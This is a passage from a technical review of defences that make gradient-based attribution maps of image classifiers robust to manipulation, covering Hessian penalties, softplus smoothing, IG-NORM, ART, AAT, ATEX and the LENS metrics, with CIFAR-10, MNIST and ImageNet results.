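For the maximum and its smooth copy with $\beta=1$, the squared difference between the gradients is about 0.50 at $(0.51,\,0.50)$ and 0.19 at $(0.9,\,0.1)$. Surrogates of large networks are often only implicit, so the experiments instead compare how much fine detail the maps contain. On a ReLU network trained on ten ImageNet classes, the plain gradient scored 0.390 for fine detail and SmoothGrad scored 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The gap for Integrated Gradients was only 0.007. This comparison can miss differences because two maps can contain equally fine detail in different places.

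The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so it is perfectly faithful by that measure, however unstable it is. Infidelity measures how poorly an explanation predicts the effect of larger perturbations. In the MNIST experiments of *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, more smoothing in SmoothGrad first lowered infidelity and then raised it, while sensitivity kept falling. Moderate smoothing therefore improved both faithfulness and robustness by these measures, and only stronger smoothing reduced faithfulness while improving robustness.

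The reviewer also asked about training a network with softplus units from the beginning. The explained network would then be the one that makes the predictions, so there would be no mismatch. But, as the reviewer pointed out, nothing guarantees that the trained network has less curvature than a ReLU network, because the bound also depends on the weights. Training can even undo the smoothing completely, since

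$$\tfrac{1}{1000}\,\mathrm{softplus}_{1}(1000\,z)=\mathrm{softplus}_{1000}(z).$$

A network with $\beta=1$ can therefore learn a bend as sharp as a network with $\beta=1000$ can, if the weights before a unit become 1,000 times larger and those after it 1,000 times smaller. Training for low curvature, which researchers later tried on CIFAR-10, has to limit the weights as well as $\beta$.

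## A CIFAR-10 network trained to have low curvature

A softplus copy gives steadier maps, but they describe the copy rather than the deployed network. Training the deployed network itself to have low curvature removes this mismatch. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) does this with weight decay, softplus units from the start, and a penalty on the Hessian, leaving the explanation methods unchanged. The smoother classifier may be less accurate, a risk that a copy used only for explanations avoids.

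### From the Hessian to a bound on the explanation

Suppose an attacker moves an image from $x$ to $x'$ along a path $\gamma(t)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. At each moment the gradient changes at the rate $H\gamma'(t)$, where $H$ is the Hessian at that point of the path. Adding up these changes gives

$$\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)=\int_0^1 H(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)\,dt.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|H\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H$. If it never exceeds some number $H^*$, then

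$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le H^*\int_0^1\|\gamma'(t)\|\,dt=H^*\,L(\gamma).$$

The gradient can therefore change by at most the largest Hessian norm times the length $L$ of the path. This bound holds for any path, so the best choice is the straight line, whose length is the distance between the two images.

When a softplus unit replaces the ReLU in the maximum function, the Hessian norm is at most $\beta/2$, so the gradient changes by at most $\beta/2$ times the distance between two points. The points $(0.51,\,0.50)$ and $(0.50,\,0.51)$ are about 0.014 apart. At $\beta=1$, the bound and the actual change in the gradient are both 0.0071. At $\beta=1000$, the bound is 7.1 and the actual change is 1.4.

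The curvature theorem for unmodified networks required a constant output along the path and a minimum length for the gradient. The new bound requires neither, so it also covers attacks that shift the output slightly. But it limits the change in the raw gradient, not in the normalised heatmaps that people look at. Dividing a network's output by 1,000 divides $H^*$ by 1,000 but leaves every normalised heatmap unchanged. A small Hessian norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the gradient stays large in comparison. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) later combined a penalty on the distance between gradients with one on the angle between them, which does not depend on scale.

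### What makes the Hessian large

Dombrowski and colleagues next bound the Hessian itself. Take a fully connected network with $L$ layers, whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms $a_1,\dots,a_L$. Let the slope of its activation function never exceed $\Sigma_1$ in size, and let the second derivative never exceed $\Sigma_2$. Then

$$\|H\|_F\le\Sigma_2\sum_{m=1}^{L}\Sigma_1^{L+m-2}\,(a_1\cdots a_m)^2\,a_{m+1}\cdots a_L.$$

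The sum comes from applying the chain rule twice. Each term contains the second derivative of the activation at one layer $m$. Both differentiations pass through layer $m$ and the layers below it, so the weight norms of these layers appear squared. Only one passes through the layers above, so their norms are not squared.

The formula suggests two ways to lower the bound. The first is *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero at each training step. In a six-layer network, halving all the weight norms divides the terms of the sum by between 128 and 4,096. The second is to reduce $\beta$ in the softplus units. These have $\Sigma_1=1$ and $\Sigma_2=\beta/4$, so halving $\beta$ halves the bound if the weights stay the same.

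Like the curvature theorem, this bound is far too loose to guarantee anything in practice, so the formula is more useful as a list of things to try. In one of the six-layer networks that Dombrowski and colleagues trained, the average weight norm was about 11 and $\beta$ was 10. If every layer had that norm, the largest term would be about 10 trillion, while the average Hessian norm they measured was 92. The theorem again doesn't cover the max-pooling layers in their networks.

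A ReLU has no finite $\Sigma_2$, so Dombrowski and colleagues give a separate bound for ReLU networks. If the output stays constant along a path that crosses $K$ kinks, the gradient changes by at most $\sqrt K\,P$, where $P$ is the product of all the weight norms. The gradient's length is at most $P$, so any two gradients differ by at most $2P$. The bound therefore adds nothing once a path crosses four kinks, and in the digit classifier that Lee and colleagues measured, the nearest kink was typically only 0.0006 away. Weight decay lowers $P$, but this could just shorten the gradient without making its direction more stable, so experiments are needed to show whether it steadies the heatmaps.

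A network trained with softplus could still undo the effect of a small $\beta$ by rescaling its weights, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that this did not happen on CIFAR-10. When they lowered $\beta$ from 10 to 0.5 in networks trained without weight decay, the average weight norm stayed at about 29 and the Hessian norm fell from 504 to 39. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which recasts a network's gradient as the outcome of a game, also attributes the defence to the bounded second derivative of softplus.

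### A Hessian penalty for the price of a few backward passes

Weight decay and softplus lower the curvature indirectly. Dombrowski and colleagues also penalise it directly, by adding a term to the usual training loss $\mathcal L_0$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+\zeta\sum_{x}\|H(x)\|_F^2.$$

The sum runs over the training images, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing $H$ exactly takes one backward pass per input value, which is 3,072 passes for a single CIFAR-10 image. A random vector avoids this. Draw $v$ with independent standard normal entries. The $i$-th entry of $Hv$ is $\sum_j H_{ij}v_j$, and squaring it produces products $v_jv_k$. These average to 1 if $j=k$ and to 0 otherwise, so only the squared entries of $H$ survive:

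$$\mathbb E\,\|Hv\|^2=\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2=\|H\|_F^2.$$

Two backward passes give $Hv$ without storing the matrix $H$. The first computes $\nabla f$, and the second differentiates the scalar $\nabla f^\top v$.

For the softplus maximum with $\beta=1$ near the tie, $\|Hv\|^2=(v_1-v_2)^2/8$. Its average is $1/4$, the correct value of $\|H\|_F^2$, but single draws vary widely because this function curves in only one direction. An image classifier presumably curves in many directions, so their errors partly cancel. Dombrowski and colleagues found a relative error of only about 6% with one random vector per image, the number they used in training.

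The Hessian of a plain ReLU network is zero inside every linear region, so this penalty is also zero and has no effect on the weights during training. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore used it only in softplus networks. Attackers face the same problem, because they need to know how the gradient responds to changes in the pixels. They usually replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation while searching for the manipulation.

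### The CIFAR-10 results

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues used it to train 145 versions of a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, varying the weight decay, activation function and Hessian penalty. They then added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and compared the maps before and after. They chose noise levels that lowered accuracy only mildly. The highest level, 0.025, was a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range, or about six grey levels out of 255.

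The table shows the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps with and without this noise. A value of 1 means the two maps have the same pattern.

| Network | Test accuracy | Correlation | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.75% | 0.32 | undefined |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.63% | 0.45 | undefined |
| Softplus, weight decay | 88.84% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| Softplus, weight decay, penalty $10^{-6}$ | 88.24% | 0.73 | 17.7 |
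| Softplus, weight decay, penalty $10^{-4}$ | 86.54% | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| Softplus, weight decay, penalty $10^{-2}$ | 82.72% | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| Softplus, penalty $10^{-6}$, no weight decay | 85.74% | 0.73 | 21.5 |

The softplus networks in the table have $\beta=10$, and the weight decay, where present, is $5\times10^{-4}$.

Dombrowski and colleagues call the network with all three measures and a penalty of $10^{-6}$ robust. It is 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the original, but this comparison favors it because the original was trained without the usual weight decay. It is 0.4 points less accurate than the ReLU network with weight decay. Stronger penalties reduce accuracy further. Increasing the penalty from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ lowers accuracy by almost 4 points and raises the correlation by only 0.02.

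Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that combining the measures works best. Their results support this for accuracy and stability together, but not for stability alone, since with a penalty of $10^{-6}$ the correlation is 0.73 with or without weight decay. Most of the stability comes from the penalty, and weight decay mainly helps accuracy.

Strong weight decay can also make the raw Hessian norm misleading. A softplus network with ten times the usual weight decay and no penalty had a Hessian norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64. Another with a penalty of $10^{-5}$ and no weight decay had a similar norm, 8.5, but a correlation of 0.84. This is likely because weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, so the change in the map stays large relative to the map itself.

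The robust network also improved maps that its training never targeted:

| Explanation | Original network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The high starting values at the bottom of the table are not necessarily an advantage. Wang and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation from their own experiments because it may not be sensitive to the model, and a map that hardly depends on the model can be stable without explaining what the model does.

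Low curvature also isn't the same as being close to linear. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* compares penalties on the half-moons dataset, which has two features and two crescent-shaped classes. Training against changes in the explanation made the classifier locally linear, while the Hessian penalty left it smooth but still curved, with gradients that could be misleading. CIFAR-10 and half-moons are both small problems, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses a ResNet-50.

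### Random noise is an easy opponent

Dombrowski and colleagues used only random noise in these experiments and never optimised a manipulation against the trained network, although they describe the noisy images as "adversarially perturbed". Their appendices add Laplace noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few random pixels black or white. Softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less under salt-and-pepper noise than under Gaussian noise.

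The Gaussian test is also very close to what the penalty trains for. Noise $\sigma v$ changes the gradient by about $\sigma Hv$, so the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|H\|_F^2$, which is the penalty multiplied by a constant. The improvement in correlation is therefore unsurprising.

An attacker looks for the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, and its rate of change there is the size of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, $|\xi_{\max}|$. For the same total change to the image, the attacker's effect exceeds that of typical random noise by a factor of about

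$$\frac{\sqrt d\,|\xi_{\max}|}{\|H\|_F}.$$

This factor ranges from 1, when the curvature is equally strong in all directions, to $\sqrt d$ (about 55 for CIFAR-10), when it is all in one direction. Two networks could therefore do equally well in the noise test even though one is far easier to attack. Since $|\xi_{\max}|$ never exceeds $\|H\|_F$, the penalty should also give some protection against attackers, but the noise results don't show how much.

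### Penalising the sharpest bend

Wang and colleagues aim at the worst case directly. They call an attribution method locally robust at $x$, with constant $\lambda$ and radius $\delta$, if

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\le\lambda\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all } x' \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } x.$$

This is a *Lipschitz condition*, a limit on how fast a function can change. The gradient of the maximum violates it for every $\lambda$, because near the line $x_1=x_2$ the gradient jumps by $\sqrt2$ over arbitrarily short distances. If a model has second derivatives, its gradient changes by at most $\delta\,|\xi_{\max}|$ within the radius, to first order.

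Their training method, Smooth Surface Regularization, therefore penalises the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian. Unlike the penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues, it works on ReLU networks, because it uses the Hessian of the training loss instead of the class score. Inside a linear region the class scores are linear, but the loss passes them through a softmax, which is curved. The Hessian of the loss is then

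$$\tilde H=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top,$$

where $p$ contains the class probabilities and the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores. With ten classes, the largest eigenvalue can be computed from a 10 × 10 matrix instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one.

This shortcut has a catch. With two classes, whose scores have gradients $w_1$ and $w_2$, the largest eigenvalue is

$$p_1(1-p_1)\,\|w_1-w_2\|^2.$$

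The penalty discourages steep gradients on images where the classifier is unsure. At $p_1=0.99$ it is only a twenty-fifth as strong as at $p_1=0.5$. It doesn't include the ReLU kinks, where all the change in a ReLU network's score gradients happens. The penalty may still make the maps more stable, but that wouldn't follow from the theorem about the Hessian of the explained score.

Wang and colleagues did test it with attacks. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 500 images, changing each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. One attack was meant to displace the highest-scoring pixels, and the other to turn the map into a chosen target. They measured the cosine distance between the original and manipulated maps, which is 0 when the maps have the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. They then plotted this distance against the four attack strengths and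 used the area under the curve as the score. A score of 0 means nothing changed, and 3 means the maps were perpendicular at every strength. The next table shows results for plain gradient maps under the attack on the highest-scoring pixels. It also includes an overlap score for the top 20 pixels, which runs from 0 to 3 as well, but higher is better.

| Training | Distance | Top-20 overlap | Training accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
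|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.51 | not listed | not listed |
| Smooth Surface Regularization | 0.45 | 0.68 | 81.2% | 11 |
| Adversarial training | 0.55 | 0.43 | 82.9% | 14 |
| Penalty on changes in Integrated Gradients | 0.12 | 1.55 | 49.5% | 26 |

Adversarial training means training on images altered to mislead the classifier. Under the attack towards a target map, the distance was 0.72 with standard training, 0.41 with Smooth Surface Regularization and 0.47 with adversarial training. Penalizing changes in Integrated Gradients gave by far the steadiest maps, but the network classified only half of its training images correctly.

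The ranking of the methods is fragile. Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training gave much steadier maps when they rescaled the pixel values to run from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, a publicly released, adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a distance of 0.31, compared with 0.93 for the standard network. Raising the strength of their own penalty from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the training accuracy from 81% to 62%.

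Smooth Surface Regularization reduced the distance by a third, but the overlap remained low, rising only from 0.51 to 0.68 out of 3. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, explain that low curvature limits how far the scores can move but doesn't widen the gaps between them, so a tiny movement can swap two features that are nearly tied. In the softplus maximum, the top feature changes exactly when the input crosses the line $x_1=x_2$, whatever the value of $\beta$. Smoothing makes the two scores almost equal on both sides of that line, but someone who reads only the top of the ranking still sees a complete reversal.

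### Smoothing without retraining, and borrowed attacks

For people who can't retrain their network, Wang and colleagues propose Uniform Gradient, which is SmoothGrad with uniform noise. The table shows how much smoothing helps in their ImageNet tests on a standard ResNet-50. It gives the distances for the attack on the highest-scoring pixels, aimed either at each explanation itself or only at the plain gradient.

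| Explanation | Attack aimed at this explanation | Attack aimed at the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Averaging over noise roughly halved the damage on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it barely helped against the same attack, with distances of 0.62 for SmoothGrad and 0.67 for Uniform Gradient, compared with 0.70 for the plain gradient. Image size may be one reason, but both methods also used more noise on ImageNet relative to the range of pixel values, with twice as much for SmoothGrad and up to 13 times as much for Uniform Gradient.

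Attacks designed for the plain gradient and reused against other explanations matter because they take less computation. In these experiments, each step against the plain gradient needs one gradient, while each step against the other explanations needs 50. An attacker who doesn't know which explanation the auditor will use can target the plain gradient and expect Integrated Gradients to change almost as much.

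The two columns are nearly identical, which is odd because an attack built for SmoothGrad should beat one built for something else, unless the SmoothGrad attack is weak. Each attack ran for only 50 steps, and the SmoothGrad attack had to follow a noisy estimate of the map. A longer or better-designed attack might well produce larger distances, so 0.49 and 0.41 are best treated as lower limits on what an attacker can achieve.

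Wang and colleagues also argue that attacks transfer less between explanations when the model is smooth. But in their transfer experiment they smoothed only the explanations, on a network with standard training, so they didn't test whether a network trained for low curvature would resist attacks designed against a different explanation.

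## Networks trained against changes in their attributions

A Hessian penalty limits how fast the gradient can change. Training can also target the attribution itself. At each step, an algorithm searches for a nearby image whose attribution is very different, and the weight update then reduces that difference. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, designed the first such defence against the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. One version of it is the penalty on changes in Integrated Gradients that Wang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

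### Integrated Gradients between an image and its neighbour

Chen and colleagues call this version IG-NORM. It minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x\to x')\big\|_1\Big].$$

Here $\ell(x,y)$ is the classification loss on image $x$ with label $y$, and each pixel of the neighbour $x'$ can differ from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x\to x')$ is the Integrated Gradients of the loss, with $x$ as the baseline and $x'$ as the input. The 1-norm sums the absolute values of the scores.

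Replacing the norm with a plain sum and setting $\lambda=1$ turns this into ordinary adversarial training. By completeness, the scores sum to the change in loss, so the objective for one image becomes

$$\ell(x,y)+\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x',y)-\ell(x,y)\big]=\max_{x'}\ell(x',y).$$

Adversarial training therefore gives some control over attributions, but the control is weak because positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum. In a one-layer network with a typical loss, the scores can't cancel at the worst neighbour, where every pixel moves in the direction that raises the loss. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum and the norm then give the same objective. In another special case, the gradient at $x$ alone approximates Integrated Gradients, and the penalty becomes a much older one on the size of the gradient.

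Their second version, IG-SUM-NORM, combines adversarial training with the norm:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(x',y)+\beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x\to x')\|_1\big\}\Big].$$

The norm can also miss large changes in the maps users normally see, which are computed from a fixed baseline. With the maximum of two numbers in place of the loss, Integrated Gradients from the baseline $(0,0)$ gives $(0.51,\,0)$ at the input $(0.51,\,0.50)$ and $(0,\,0.51)$ at $(0.50,\,0.51)$, a complete reversal. But the scores computed along the path from the first input to the second are only $(-0.005,\,0.005)$, so the penalty is 0.01. The function $f=x_1$ gets the same penalty for these inputs, although its map barely changes.

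### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and flowers (Flower). They attacked the Integrated Gradients maps of correctly classified test images while keeping the predicted class the same. *Top-k overlap* is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top $k$ after the attack, with $k=1000$ for Flower and $k=100$ for the other datasets. Kendall's rank correlation compares the order of all pixels before and after the attack.

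| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Top-k overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 99.2% | 47% | 0.18 |
| | adversarial | 98.4% | 63% | 0.24 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.3% | 72% | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | standard | 90.9% | 39% | 0.46 |
| | adversarial | 85.7% | 46% | 0.63 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.4% | 72% | 0.67 |
| GTSRB | standard | 98.6% | 54% | 0.68 |
| | adversarial | 97.6% | 69% | 0.75 |
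| | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.7% | 74% | 0.77 |
| Flower | standard | 86.8% | 8% | 0.50 |
| | adversarial | 83.8% | 56% | 0.78 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 66% | 0.80 |

IG-SUM-NORM gave steadier maps than adversarial training on all four datasets, but adversarial training alone achieved more than half of the gain in overlap on all but Fashion-MNIST. IG-NORM also had higher overlap than adversarial training on every dataset, but its rank correlation was slightly lower on Fashion-MNIST and Flower. Chen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as very small, although it exceeds 5 points on Fashion-MNIST.

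The optimisation also worked poorly. When training with IG-NORM on MNIST stopped, the classification loss was about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the second derivatives, which may be numerically unstable in deep networks. They report that training became very unstable as depth increased.

### Making the gradient resemble the image

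Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, replace the penalty on Integrated Gradients with one that makes the gradient look like the image. Their method is called ART. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the correct class's score. Its change between neighbours is

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)=\big[g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\big]-\big[g(x)-x\big]+\delta.$$

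By the triangle inequality, if $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$,

$$\max_\delta\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le 2\max_\delta\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon.$$

If the gradient stays close to the image throughout the neighbourhood, it can't change much, because the image itself barely changes there. The same is true of any target that barely changes between neighbours, even one fixed picture for all inputs. The image is used because, in practice, adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that resemble their inputs.

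ART's loss measures this resemblance by the cosine of the angle between gradient and image:

$$L_{\text{attr}}=\log\Big(1+\exp\big[\cos(g_{\text{wrong}},x)-\cos(g_{\text{correct}},x)\big]\Big).$$

$g_{\text{wrong}}$ is the gradient of the highest-scoring wrong class. The loss falls as the correct class's gradient aligns with the image and the wrong class's gradient turns away from it. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so the loss doesn't control the distances in the bound. If gradients and images are scaled to length 1, two gradients can be at most 2 apart, so the bound is informative only when it is below 2. This requires a cosine above 0.5 across the neighbourhood.

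Each training step starts from a randomly perturbed image, takes three search steps to increase $L_{\text{attr}}$, and trains on the result. When computing $L_{\text{attr}}$, the algorithm replaces the ReLUs with softplus units, which provide the second derivatives. Singh and colleagues then ran the same kind of test as Chen and colleagues on four datasets, including SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

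| Dataset | Overlap: standard | Overlap: adversarial | Overlap: ART | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: adversarial | Accuracy: ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 69% | 93% | 95.3% | 87.3% | 89.8% |
| SVHN | 60% | 40% | 61% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | 69% | 86% | 92% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Flower | 38% | 81% | 80% | 93.9% | 92.6% | 93.2% |

ART was more accurate than adversarial training on every dataset, and its attribution maps were much steadier on CIFAR-10. ART also did better on CIFAR-10 when the attack aimed for a chosen target map, with an overlap of 71% compared with 32% for adversarial training.

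The comparison with IG-SUM-NORM is less convincing. On Flower, ART's overlap was 80% and IG-SUM-NORM's was 66%, but Singh and colleagues took the 66% from Chen and colleagues' earlier paper. Adversarial training alone reached 81% in the newer experiments and only 56% in the earlier ones, so differences in setup could explain ART's whole lead. Singh and colleagues ran attacks of up to 500 steps only against the network's predictions, so a longer attack on the maps might still succeed.

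### One objective for all of these methods

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, show that these designs are special cases of one framework:

$$\min_\theta\sum_x\Big\{\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'}d\big[S(x'),\,S^T(x)\big]\Big\}.$$

$S$ can be any smooth attribution method and $d$ any smooth measure of difference. The target $S^T(x)$ is usually the map of the unchanged image, but it could also be a map that an expert has drawn. A second form also puts the classification loss inside the maximum to protect predictions, and it reduces to adversarial training when $\lambda=0$. IG-NORM is the first form with the 1-norm as $d$ and the original image as the baseline. ART's penalty is the first form with the alignment between gradient and image as $S$.

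Ivankay and colleagues use the framework to build AAT, which compares the maps that a user would see. AAT computes Integrated Gradients from a black image for both $x$ and $x'$, and penalises $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. For the two inputs of the maximum function, $r=-1$, so the penalty is 1, the highest possible, whereas IG-NORM's penalty was 0.01. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) lists a later objective, IGR, that also compares the two maps directly, using their cosine similarity.

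The direct comparison also avoids a weakness of ART on images with many black pixels. If black is encoded as 0, a black pixel adds nothing to the product of image and gradient, so ART has no target for the gradient there. Rescaling the pixels to run from −1 to 1 barely helped, and it arbitrarily makes negative gradients the target at black pixels.

| Dataset | Overlap: standard | Overlap: adversarial | Overlap: ART | Overlap: AAT | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: AAT |
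|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 91.5% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 89.9% | 73.7% |
| GTSRB | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 89.1% | 88.4% |

The ART figures for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB come from Singh and colleagues. AAT did best on the two datasets with mostly black backgrounds but lost 16 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into broad classes, AAT nearly matched ART's overlap and was 6 points more accurate.

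AAT can also keep attribution maps steady without keeping predictions steady. An attack on the predictions reduced an AAT-trained network's accuracy on Restricted ImageNet to 0.02%, compared with 68% for an adversarially trained network. This is possible because AAT's search stops when the predicted class changes, and because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If every attribution score doubles, $r$ is still 1, but by completeness the difference between the output and its value at the baseline also doubles.

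The attack in these tests used only seven steps and the same settings as the search during training, so the test was lenient on AAT. Ivankay and colleagues also found that the measured overlap depends considerably on the attack's softplus parameter. At extreme values the second derivatives vanish, so the attack fails and the maps look more robust than they are.

The overlap of plain gradient maps also depends on the random starting weights. When Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks with seven ways of drawing these weights, the overlap ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 for standard training, from 0.11 to 0.40 for adversarial training and from 0.30 to 0.39 for AAT, while accuracy hardly varied. A small difference between two methods, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

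### Training on outputs at sampled points

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, avoid both the second derivatives and the search. Their method, ATEX, fine-tunes a new network $g$ to imitate a trained softplus network $f$. For each image, it computes the SmoothGrad explanation of $f$ and samples points $x^i$ along that direction. From each $x^i$, it then takes random steps perpendicular to the explanation, which lead to points $x^p$. The training loss is

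$$L\big(g(x),f(x)\big)+\alpha\sum_{x^i}\sum_{x^p}L\big(g(x^p),f(x^i)\big).$$

The second term trains $g$ to keep its output constant in the directions perpendicular to the explanation. If it succeeds, the surfaces of constant output are flat near $x$, and the gradient's direction stays the same.

For the maximum at the tie $(0.5,\,0.5)$, SmoothGrad gives $(1/2,\,1/2)$, and the perpendicular steps lead to points such as $(0.51,\,0.49)$. The maximum there is 0.51, but the new function has to output 0.5, so it becomes the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$. This removes the corner and makes the gradient constant, but adds a small error to the output.

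Tang and colleagues compared ATEX with ordinary training of the same softplus networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, an attack that suppressed the 50 most important pixels, with pixel changes of up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, left an overlap of 0.70 for networks trained with ATEX and 0.48 for those trained ordinarily. On MNIST, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 88.4% to 87.0% as the sampling range grew from 0.02 to 0.08. ATEX did better in all but one of their comparisons, but they didn't compare it with IG-NORM or ART, or test it on colour photographs.

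### When a shift of one pixel counts as failure

Most of these results rely on top-k overlap, which Kamath, Mittal and colleagues consider misleading in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023). Suppose the four highest-scoring pixels of a 10 × 10 image are at (3, 3), (3, 7), (7, 3) and (7, 7), given as row and column. If each moves one column to the right, none of the old positions remains in the top four, so the overlap is 0, just as it would be if all four had moved to a far corner. If the four had been side by side in one row, the same shift would have left an overlap of 0.75.

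Kamath and colleagues propose a family of measures called LENS, which count a pixel as preserved if it lies within a small window around a top pixel of the other map. With 3 × 3 windows, the one-column shift scores 1 and the move to the far corner scores 0. LENS has two versions, precision and recall, which differ in which map's pixels get the windows.

They also propose choosing top pixels that are spread out. An algorithm picks the highest-scoring pixel, excludes its neighbours, and repeats until it has $k$ pixels. The next table shows their results for Integrated Gradients under the top-k attack, with 5 × 5 windows for Flower and 3 × 3 windows for the other datasets.

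| Dataset | Training | Top-k overlap | LENS recall | LENS recall, spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 0.464 | 0.621 | 0.659 |
| | adversarial | 0.538 | 0.613 | 0.657 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 0.641 | 0.782 | 0.670 |
| Fashion-MNIST | standard | 0.384 | 0.912 | 0.840 |
| | adversarial | 0.744 | 0.957 | 0.849 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 0.695 | 0.961 | 0.844 |
| Flower | standard | 0.179 | 0.409 | 0.948 |
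| | adversarial | 0.594 | 0.844 | 0.973 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 0.618 | 0.872 | 0.975 |

On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training scores highest on overlap but slightly lower than IG-SUM-NORM on LENS recall. On MNIST, its advantage over standard training disappears. On Flower, the large gap between standard training and both defences remains with LENS recall but almost disappears with spread-out pixels.

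The new measures have the opposite problem, because high scores are too easy to get. Two unrelated random sets of 100 pixels in a 28 × 28 image overlap by only 0.13 on average, but about two thirds of the pixels in one set lie within a 3 × 3 window of the other. For Flower, the windows around 1,000 spread-out pixels contain up to 25,000 positions, counting overlaps, while the image has only 16,384 pixels. Scores of 0.95 and 0.97 are therefore weak evidence of which defence is better.

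LENS without the spreading is more useful for separating noise from attacks. On ImageNet, random noise left an overlap of 0.31 but a LENS recall of 0.85 with 7 × 7 windows, so most top pixels had moved only a little. The attack left an overlap of 0.05 and a recall of 0.28, so it had moved most of them farther. These attacks were designed to reduce overlap, not LENS. Kamath and colleagues tried to attack LENS directly, but their attack lowered even LENS less than the attacks on overlap did, so nobody knows how far a good attack could lower it.

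They also surveyed people, and 70% of the answers agreed with LENS rather than top-k overlap. But an answer counted as agreeing with LENS if the person saw no difference, found both maps relevant to the image, or preferred the manipulated map. It counted as agreeing with overlap only if the person preferred the original map.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that adversarial training's advantage disappears on larger datasets, but their ImageNet comparison used random noise, not an attack. Adversarial training lowered the overlap of Integrated Gradients maps from 0.26 to 0.19 but raised that of DeepLIFT maps from 0.29 to 0.56. Under Ivankay and colleagues' attack on Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training raised the overlap from 0.08 to 0.81, so the conclusion probably doesn't extend to attacks.

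Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, an objection similar to the one Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made to the first attacks. LENS doesn't address this problem, because it also compares only the maps.

### What each design needs

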